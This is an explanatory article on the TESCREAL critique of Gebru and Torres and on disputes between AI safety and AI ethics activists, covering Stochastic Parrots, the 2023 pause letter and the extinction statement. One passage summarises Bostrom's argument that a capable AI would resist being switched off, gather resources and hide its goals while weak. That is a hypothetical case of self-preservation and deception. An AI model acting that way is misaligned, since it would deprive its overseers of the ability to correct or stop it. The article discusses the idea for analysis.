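# The TESCREAL critique and alliances between AI safety and AI ethics activists

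## AI safety and AI ethics before 2023

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the term in 2023. They argue that the seven form a single bundle with roots in eugenics, and that this bundle drives much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes the argument.

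The same ideas shaped much of AI safety, the movement that warns of humans losing control of advanced AI. The critique has practical consequences for activists because safety campaigners often want restraints on the same companies as those who campaign against AI's present harms, usually under the name of AI ethics. If Gebru and Torres are right, ethics campaigners should think carefully before accepting help from the safety side. Relations between the two groups were poor before the acronym TESCREAL was coined, and most of the reasons date from 2020 to 2022.

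### The two communities

AI safety researchers ask how humans can keep control of AI systems more capable than humans, and how to prevent a catastrophe, including human extinction, if control fails. The technical core of the field is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. AI ethics researchers ask whom existing systems harm and who benefits from them. They study discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and the concentration of power in a few companies.

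In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the difference between the two fields as mostly one of emphasis. His own work is largely on safety, and his list of ethics topics somewhat reflects this. It covers bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and AI's carbon footprint, but leaves out labour and corporate power, which many ethicists would put first. He also objects to the common labels of "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety. In 2020 the most careful forecast available put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, which is hardly long-term.

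The two fields also had different institutions. AI safety developed in small dedicated institutes. The United States had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, while Britain had Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Safety teams inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came later. A few very rich donors paid for much of this work. Torres traced some of the funding in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk both gave large sums to the Oxford institute. Tallinn also co-founded the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. The biggest funder was Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz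 and his wife, Cari Tuna.

AI ethics had no comparable patron. Its people worked in universities, civil rights groups and nonprofits such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, with grants from general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. They met at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Some of the most prominent worked for technology companies, so both communities drew part of their income from the firms they worried about.

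### The seven ideologies and the origins of AI risk

The table gives each ideology in its modern form. Its dates for transhumanism and effective altruism come from Globaia's guide, which simplifies Gebru and Torres's paper for a general audience.

| Ideology | Core idea | Dates | Leading figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human biological limits. | Word 1957, movement late 1980s | Nick Bostrom, philosopher |
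| Extropianism | A libertarian strain of transhumanism that seeks open-ended growth in intelligence, lifespan and wealth. | Late 1980s and 1990s | Max More, philosopher |
| Singularitarianism | Machines smarter than humans will arrive fairly soon and set off change too fast to foresee. People should help that transition go well. | 1990s and 2000s | Ray Kurzweil, inventor |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and remake much of the universe. | Russian forerunner in the late 19th century, modern manifesto 2010 | Ben Goertzel, AI researcher |
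| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better by using probability theory and the psychology of bias. (The older philosophical doctrine of the same name is unrelated.) | Mid-2000s, website LessWrong 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can per unit of money or effort. | Centre for Effective Altruism 2011 | Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers |
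| Longtermism | Positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. | Ideas early 2000s, word 2017 | William MacAskill |

Several of these movements began on an email list that More's Extropians ran in the 1990s, where people argued about life extension, uploading minds into computers and machine intelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then a teenager, both posted to it. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Within a few years he had concluded that such a machine would not be kind by default, and the institute began working on how to make it safe.

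Bostrom, working in academia, coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 for any event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cut down its potential. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Critics object mainly to the second half of his definition, which depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Bostrom includes posthuman minds, colonised galaxies and vast populations living in computer simulations.

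Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the case for AI risk its standard form, which Häggström sets out as two premises. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable machine need not share human values. The second is that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and, while it is still weak, to hide its goals. In the usual example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The argument does not require transhumanism, so a reader can reject every hope in the table and still worry about AI.

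Many of the same people, though, were involved in several of these movements. At a live event that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres pointed out that Bostrom had close ties to the rationalists and the effective altruists, helped found longtermism, and for years ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres said an acronym was needed because spelling out such links for each person had become unmanageable in a draft paper.

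Effective altruism brought money and recruits to AI safety. The movement started with global poverty, and its early advice included "earning to give", the idea that taking a lucrative job and donating the salary can do more good than helping directly. It later began counting future people in its calculations. If most people who will ever live are yet to be born, small changes to the odds of extinction seem to outweigh nearly everything else. Globaia notes that the movement's career-advice arm now lists technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top causes.

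### Stochastic parrots and the break with Google

In March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the ethics side's best-known work on language models. They asked whether these systems, which learn to predict text, had become too big. The largest had 8.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2019 and 1.57 trillion in 2021.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the environmental harm of training large language models. An earlier study had estimated that a single training procedure, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The paper asks whether people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan should bear this harm when nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. It then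 argues that text from the web overrepresents young users and rich countries, and that models trained on it absorb and can amplify the prejudices it contains.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for arguing that a language model strings together linguistic forms according to how often they occur together, without reference to their meaning. It calls such a model a "stochastic parrot" and argues that readers supply the meaning they find in its output. Fluent errors can cause harm. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper recommends that developers weigh energy costs before starting, collect only as much data as they can document, and look for research directions other than making models larger.

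These harms don't require a machine smarter than people, but the remedy would have slowed the same models that safety researchers were beginning to fear. The camps disagreed about the diagnosis. If a language model only recombines text, then warnings that its successors could seize power look like fantasy or advertising. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the other side in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. He granted that GPT-3 made silly mistakes, such as confidently answering that a two-legged cheetah would beat a four-legged zebra in a race. But each new model tended to correct the previous one's mistakes, as later models continued to do, so he thought it very risky to base a case against AI on such failures.

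Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper before it was published. She was co-lead of the company's ethical AI team, and known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate on women and people of colour. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had forced her out, as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported. Managors had asked her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had written, and said that without an answer she would discuss a leaving date. Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru has always maintained that she did not resign and was fired.

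About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a protest letter. Google later also dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. The published paper lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. Bender's slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021) credit seven people, including Mitchell.

Exactly a year after her exit, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) outside the industry, with money from foundations. The dispute over her exit gave ethicists a concrete reason to distrust research funded by AI companies, which by 2022 included a good deal of AI safety research.

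### Torres turns against longtermism

Torres had belonged to the camp they later criticized. They grew up in an evangelical family that talked a lot about the Rapture, lost their faith, and for about a decade called themselves a transhumanist and later a longtermist and effective altruist. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, spent several months as a visiting scholar at the Cambridge centre, and in 2017 published a book introducing the study of existential risk. In 2021 they broke with longtermism in print.

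In the Current Affairs essay, published that July, Torres attacked the arithmetic behind longtermism. Suppose one can either lift a billion living people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who, by Bostrom's estimate, could exist if humans colonised our supercluster of galaxies. That percentage comes to 10 billion people, so the second option would benefit ten times as many. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had made a similar calculation in earnest. If there are 10¹⁴ lives to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) is worth a million lives. Torres argued that, by this reasoning, a climate disaster that killed billions but left civilisation able to recover would hardly matter. Torres also quoted the doctoral thesis of the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who wrote that saving a life in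 a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because it has larger knock-on effects.

The sums are right and the quotations are real, but Torres trimmed some of the quotations. Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four begins "for standard utilitarians". The essay drops those words, so a statement of what one moral theory implies reads as an instruction to everybody. The essay's charge that longtermists silence dissent is harder to assess, because Torres wrote that three colleagues had pulled out of joint work under pressure but did not name them.

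A second essay, *Against longtermism*, followed in Aeon that autumn. Torres, a former longtermist, called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" and worried that people who place humanity's supposed potential above everything else may accept terrible means of securing it.

Gebru quoted the Aeon essay in a Twitter thread against AI safety and longtermism, bringing the two lines of criticism together. Some effective altruists were dismayed because they had thought of her as a friend. *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors*, a post on the movement's online forum, called her dismissal from Google unfair, urged people to support her and Mitchell as much as possible, and suggested that the two groups should be natural allies. It also mentioned her recent tweet about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

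### FTX and the Wired essay

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous example of earning to give, and his FTX Future Fund had quickly become a major source of longtermist grants. Aaronson, who had been thinking of entering the fund's essay contest, told his audience that Bankman-Fried had gone from $15 billion to less than nothing in two days. He called it a calamity for effective altruists, who had been counting on the money. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse helped critics who had already been warning that a philosophy with such large goals could be used to excuse unethical means.

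Gebru made her own case in Wired on 30 November, under the headline "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She argued that the movement's donors had spent heavily on preventing an imagined AGI apocalypse, and that much of the money had gone to companies racing to build AGI. She also argued that the people those companies were already hurting, such as underpaid data workers and artists whose work they had taken, got little attention.

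Effective altruists did fund AI companies. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Bankman-Fried and his associates put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. It is much less clear whether that money turned the field towards giant models. OpenAI built one of the twelve large language models that Bender and colleagues listed in 2021. Most of the others came from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia and Baidu, which had their own commercial reasons to build them and did not need effective altruists' money.

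### Attempts at reconciliation

Several researchers had anticipated the split and tried to close it. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" stop arguing over whether to focus on near-term or long-term AI. He wanted them to unite as "societalists", who want AI built for society's benefit, against people who build it only for its intellectual interest. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the near-term and long-term camps should work on the connections between their problems, because today's research and policy choices shape what is possible later.

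In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone suggested that researchers drop the two labels and state separately which AI capabilities concern them and how distant, certain and extreme the impacts are. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, under which the two sides would back the same policy while still disagreeing about why it was right.

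Stix and Maas came closest to describing what a political alliance would need. But most of these authors worked at or near institutes that study existential risk, so the offers of cooperation came largely from one side. They also treated the split as a disagreement about time horizons and priorities. By then, Torres and Gebru were objecting to the safety side's values and donors, and a better taxonomy of research topics does little to address those objections.

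Aaronson hoped for a single field that would cover every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative. He described this hope in his lecture to the effective altruism club at the University of Texas, about two weeks before the Wired essay. Häggström (2022) dates the lecture to 14 November. Aaronson had been working on AI safety for five months and spoke as a newcomer. He said that ethics people were almost all on the political left, that alignment people were often centrists or libertarians, and that each group might well feel the other was completely missing the point. He had learned that "AI ethics" and "AI alignment", which sounded like synonyms to an outsider, were "two communities that despise each other", and he compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front in the Monty Python film.

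## The 2023 pause letter and the ethicists who refused to sign

Four months after Aaronson's lecture, the two communities had their first large chance to campaign together. The Future of Life Institute, the safety organisation that Tallinn co-founded and Musk helped fund, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell refused to sign, although they had argued since 2020 that companies were building language models too large and too carelessly, and the letter cited their Stochastic Parrots paper. They published a reply attacking both the letter and the institute.

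### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs for an immediate pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, which would ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

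The institute also wanted lasting changes in governance:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to show where a piece of media came from
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

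The institute's case for a pause mixed near and distant worries. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and take over all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It added that such decisions must not go to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that an AI ethicist could have written. To show that a pause was feasible, it listed things society had already held back: human cloning, changes to inherited DNA, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. Eugenics is an awkward example, because the critics charge that longtermism itself has roots in it.

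The signatories included Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that pranksters added false names, among them Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

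The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it, so most of the people whose support the institute wanted had no chance to negotiate the wording.

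### The citation that went wrong

The institute opened the letter by asserting that extensive research shows AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. A footnote to that sentence lists twelve works alphabetically, beginning with Stochastic Parrots and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The two works hardly belong together as support for that sentence. Bender and her co-authors had denied that a language model understands anything. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quoted a Twitter thread in which Bender agreed that the labs were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was building one. She wrote that the risks in the paper were about concentrating power, reproducing oppression, and damaging the information and natural ecosystems.

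Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, answered in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he said. This is a fair general rule about footnotes, but it makes matters worse here because the sentence in question contains the phrase that the cited researchers most disliked.

Another cited researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, objected on different grounds. She had argued in a co-written paper that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change, for instance by influencing people's decisions about them. She therefore shared the institute's concern with catastrophe but not its emphasis on human-level machines, because she thought less capable AI could also pose that danger. She also called it "pretty rich"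 for Musk to sign a warning about propaganda after reports that misinformation on Twitter had risen since he bought it. Twitter was about to start charging researchers for data, which she said had already harmed her lab's work on misinformation.

### The reply of 31 March

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the 2021 paper's four listed authors, published their answer on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR. According to the summary above their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of "so-called AI" are already occurring and are caused by the people and corporations that deploy it.

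The ethicists agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, and pointed out that they had proposed them in their own paper two years earlier. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their example, watermarking and provenance systems. But the ethicists thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

The four authors first objected to the language of "powerful digital minds". In the passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they argued that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. As a result, they argued, people trust ChatGPT too readily and see the machine as the agent, so they stop holding its makers responsible. The four treated wording as a political matter because it can shift responsibility in this way. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice,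 they want the public to ask who built and sold it.

They also criticized the letter's sponsor. They said they were not surprised to see such a letter from "a longtermist organization" sympathetic to a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. The letter doesn't mention posthumans or space. The closest it comes is a hope that humanity can enjoy "a flourishing future with AI". This part of the reply therefore relies on what the ethicists knew about the institute, and could have puzzled a signatory who had read only the letter.

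They had reasons to consider the letter's backers as well as its text. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and found the idea that Musk was using it to slow down a competitor "quite hilarious". Within weeks, however, news outlets reported that Musk was backing a rival to ChatGPT. This is a good reason to doubt Musk's motives, but a weak reason to doubt Bengio's or Russell's.

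The four authors wanted companies to be regulated. Coldewey (2023) quoted their demands in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter they say 'ignores the actual harms'*. They said people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media. Companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and should be accountable for what their products produce. The authors were concerned about exploited workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

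They also objected to the institute's hope that a pause would give society "a chance to adapt". They thought this assumed the technology was coming and left the public to adjust to it. They wrote that the race to build larger models was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", since companies had chosen it for profit. On this view, a pause would slow the companies down but still let them choose the technology's direction.

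Individual comments were sharper. On Twitter, Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She also objected that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4".

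### How far apart the demands were

| Issue | Future of Life Institute, 22 March | Stochastic Parrots authors, 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | Stop for at least six months, with a government moratorium if labs do not act | No call for a pause; regulation should shape what companies build |
| Synthetic media | Watermarking and provenance systems | The same, so that people always know when they encounter it |
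| Openness | Outside audits, certification, tracking of capable systems and computing power | Disclosure of training data and model architectures |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders accountable for their products' outputs |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | Prevention of exploitative labour practices |
| Public money | Technical AI safety research | No demand |
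| Main danger | "Digital minds" that their makers cannot control | Companies that exploit workers, take data and concentrate power |

Much of the quarrel between the two sides was about framing and about who was asking. They agreed on watermarking and came close on liability. On openness they asked for different things, but one law could easily require both outside audits and disclosure of training data. If the institute had published only its list of governance measures, under a neutral sponsor, the four authors would probably have found little to denounce, except perhaps the money for safety research.

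The pause itself is the exception. The institute's FAQs explained that it applied only to new training runs, not to systems already on the market. Every harm that the four authors listed came from those existing systems or from how companies had made them. A company could have observed the pause while still selling GPT-4, underpaying the people who labelled its data and using artists' work without consent. Conversely, full disclosure of GPT-4's training data, one of the ethicists' remedies, would not have prevented a lab from training a successor that nobody could control. Each side's main measure did little to address the other's main worry, but the two measures did not conflict, so a campaign could have asked for both.

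The institute answered Mitchell's practical objection by saying that the amount of computation used in a training run is a reasonable proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This was workable, but the institute included it only in the FAQs, not in the letter that people signed.

Torres complained to Popular Science that the letter "says nothing about social justice" and does not acknowledge the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done, such as the poverty-level wages of Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT. The letter mentions jobs, propaganda and democracy, but Torres was right that it omits discrimination and the treatment of data workers. When asked whether it cared about present harms, the institute listed discrimination, bias, misinformation, economic concentration, effects on labour and environmental damage, and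 called these "not mutually exclusive challenges" with the risks of more powerful AI. It also pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. The reply was decent, but these points would have done more good in the letter.

The institute also acknowledged that its central assumption, that AGI was possible and would arrive sooner than many people had thought, might be wrong. It argued that readers who considered AGI hype could still support a pause because models were growing more powerful, nobody knew the upper limit, and malicious people could already misuse them. Bender and her colleagues could have accepted most of this argument, but not the prominence the institute gave its assumption about AGI.

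### The people who signed anyway

Some people who worked mainly on the ethics of existing technology did sign, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol; Raja Chatila, who worked on technology ethics at the Sorbonne; and Danielle Allen, who directed an ethics centre at Harvard. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, known for their criticism of social media, also signed, as did Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission that same week to stop new GPT releases. But few if any of the prominent signatories came from research on racial and gender bias, the field Gebru was known for.

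*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a class project by two MIT students, examined why people had signed the letter. The students emailed 143 people, most of them among the first hundred signatories with public addresses or early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The sample was small, people who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer, and the project did not cover those who declined to sign.

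Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said. He worried instead about misinformation, phishing and lost jobs. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names on it to attract attention. Others hoped to put pressure on regulators or give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

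Winfield is the clearest example of someone who signed the letter while sharing many of the ethicists' concerns. He was angry about the tiny pay and lack of psychological support for the Kenyan content moderators who had just sued Meta. He complained that large companies were making fortunes from publicly funded science, and he thought it absurd to pursue ever more complex AI during a climate emergency. Most of this could have appeared in the Stochastic Parrots reply to the letter, and Torres cited much the same treatment of Kenyan workers as a reason to condemn it.

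So concern for present harms did not by itself determine who signed. Many signatories seem to have decided the way Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, did. He did not agree with everything in the letter but found that on average it matched what he believed. This was close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended, in which people back one text for incompatible reasons. But the public mostly saw the text and its famous names. Struckman and Kupiec noted that the signatories' own reasons received almost no attention. Winfield's signature therefore counted as support for the institute's account of the problem, and the four authors had reason to fear that theirs would too.

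### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May another safety organisation, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. It also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who led the three companies that the March letter's signatories had most directly asked to stop.

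None of the three had signed in March. Signing then would have meant that the head of a leading lab had to halt the company's main project for six months, while the May statement committed its signatories to nothing. It did not call for a pause, a regulator or liability, and it did not mention harms from existing systems. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune (2023) that he had kept it short because longer statements can weaken a core message. The short text helped bring in people who disagreed about remedies, but it left out everything that the Stochastic Parrots authors had liked in the March letter.

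The executives' signatures looked like confirmation to critics who already suspected that talk of extinction served the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported two versions of this suspicion. Its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited Altman's marketing, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the warning might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation before, and so gained a say when lawmakers wrote the rules. Altman had appeared before a Senate committee two weeks earlier. Kantrowitz also called the centre's funding opaque, and the centre did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about it.

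In a Scientific American article that August, Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at DAIR, contrasted the statement with harms AI products were already causing, which they listed as wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Bender has not changed her mind. In May 2026, the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her as calling the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". That charge was easier to defend in 2023, when the models could do far less.

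In its defence, the safety side could again point to the accompanying material. Hendrycks said in the press release that companies and governments should deal with misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment at the same time as the risk of extinction, and the release called it crucial to address harms people were already suffering. As in March, this acknowledgement did not appear in the text that people signed.

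The marketing theory also fits some signatories much better than others. Hinton and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, for example, had no AI product to sell. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. McKibben had an obvious reason to stay away, since a new global emergency could draw attention from the climate. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

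The executives are harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, so it wanted them all to stop together. Under that pressure, a frightened executive would sign a warning and keep building, but so would a cynical one who wanted publicity and friendly regulators.

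## The TESCREAL argument of 2023 and 2024 and whether the grouping holds

When Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors called the Future of Life Institute "longtermist" in March 2023, few readers probably knew why this was an accusation. Gebru and Torres were already writing a paper that would explain it, a collaboration Gebru had started in late 2022. Torres presented the acronym TESCREAL in a Twitter thread that March, and in June published a long essay for general readers in Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The academic version came out in the online journal First Monday in April 2024.

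Gebru and Torres asked why anyone is trying to build AGI. In the Truthdig essay, Torres granted that Microsoft and Google were after profit, but thought part of the explanation was a belief that superintelligent machines could make people immortal and fill the universe with trillions of happy posthumans. On this account, the same belief explains the panic about AI, because a machine that kills everyone also destroys that future. Yudkowsky, who wants AGI research stopped, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation, would then hope for much the same future but disagree about the odds of reaching it.

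For their First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres read the movements' own writings, press investigations of the movements' finances, and histories of eugenics, according to Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. These sources can show that ideas and money passed between particular people, but not how many AI engineers hold the ideas. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working towards AGI do not hold them. They treat the seven movements as one because, they argue, the movements all descend from eugenics, have overlapping membership, and share values and a picture of the future. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety, and this argument does not depend on their claims about the movements.

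### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin and lasted into the 1970s. Its supporters tried to make certain traits more or less common over generations, by encouraging childbearing among people they considered fit and preventing it among others. Genetic engineering later raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation, and the second wave left the choice to individuals and parents instead of the state. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", and Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as a form of it.

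The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In its digest of the paper, Globaia wrongly says he developed transhumanism during his presidency. The link still holds because he had belonged to the society for decades.

Gebru had expected a vaguer influence, and she said at the Truthdig event that she was surprised by how "direct" the connection was. Her example was Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007. Goertzel wanted to create AGI because he wanted posthumans, and he said so at length in his cosmist manifesto three years later. This is good evidence of a transhumanist motive behind an early AGI project. It is evidence of eugenics only if wanting posthumans counts as eugenics, and much of the dispute over the paper is about that definition. A parent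 who would use gene editing to spare a child a disease is a eugenicist in the liberal sense, but most people who hear the word think of forced sterilization.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that Torres counts a movement as eugenicist if it has mixed with another movement that a eugenicist started. By the same rule, anybody with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The post traces effective altruism instead to MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer. The dates favour this view over Torres's claim that effective altruism emerged out of rationalism, because GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose research many early effective altruists relied on, opened in 2007, two years before LessWrong.

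Gebru and Torres can answer that they claim more than ancestry, because they also argue that the old attitudes survived. Their evidence is of uneven quality:

- In 1996 Bostrom wrote on the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Torres found the message, and Bostrom apologized in January 2023. Torres complains that he withdrew the slur but not the claim. Bostrom did call the whole email disgusting, but he left the question of genetic differences between groups to others.
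- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. A commenter on the effective altruists' forum, discussing *The TESCREAL Bungle*, pointed out that Bostrom raised the possibility and then judged it not very important.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system for people in the movement that deducted points for an IQ below 120. It also marked people down for working on poverty or climate change and up for working on AI. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported this in 2023.
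- Torres cites Singer's defence of letting parents end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Disabled people have every reason to condemn that view, but Singer's argument is about the welfare of the child and the family and has nothing to do with improving the population's genes.

The scoring system is the strongest evidence because an organization devised it, while the other items are the opinions of individuals. Together they show a milieu that put great weight on IQ and was too comfortable with people who had ugly views about race, but they don't show that such views make anyone want AGI. On its page about the paper, DAIR goes further and blames the same attitudes for AI systems that harm marginalized groups. The Stochastic Parrots paper offers a simpler cause, the prejudice in web text, which models would learn regardless of their developers' views on eugenics.

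James Hughes, a sociologist who once directed the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to Torres in 2023. They called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that ignores left-wing transhumanism. Hughes is an example, since he argued for a social-democratic version in the 2000s. A commenter on *The TESCREAL Bungle* offered another, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. Banks was a socialist, and his Culture novels describe a society without racial or gender hierarchy, where benevolent AIs rule and people routinely modify their genes. The same commenter noted that many leftists of the 1930s supported eugenics, so left-wing transhumanism could still have eugenic roots.

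Hughes and Sennesh are right that transhumanism has no fixed politics. Torres has since partly conceded this by describing the core of the bundle as a "libertarian version" of transhumanism. But the label "conspiracy theory" is unfair, because a conspiracy needs secrecy and Torres mostly relies on published manifestos, public conferences and declared donations.

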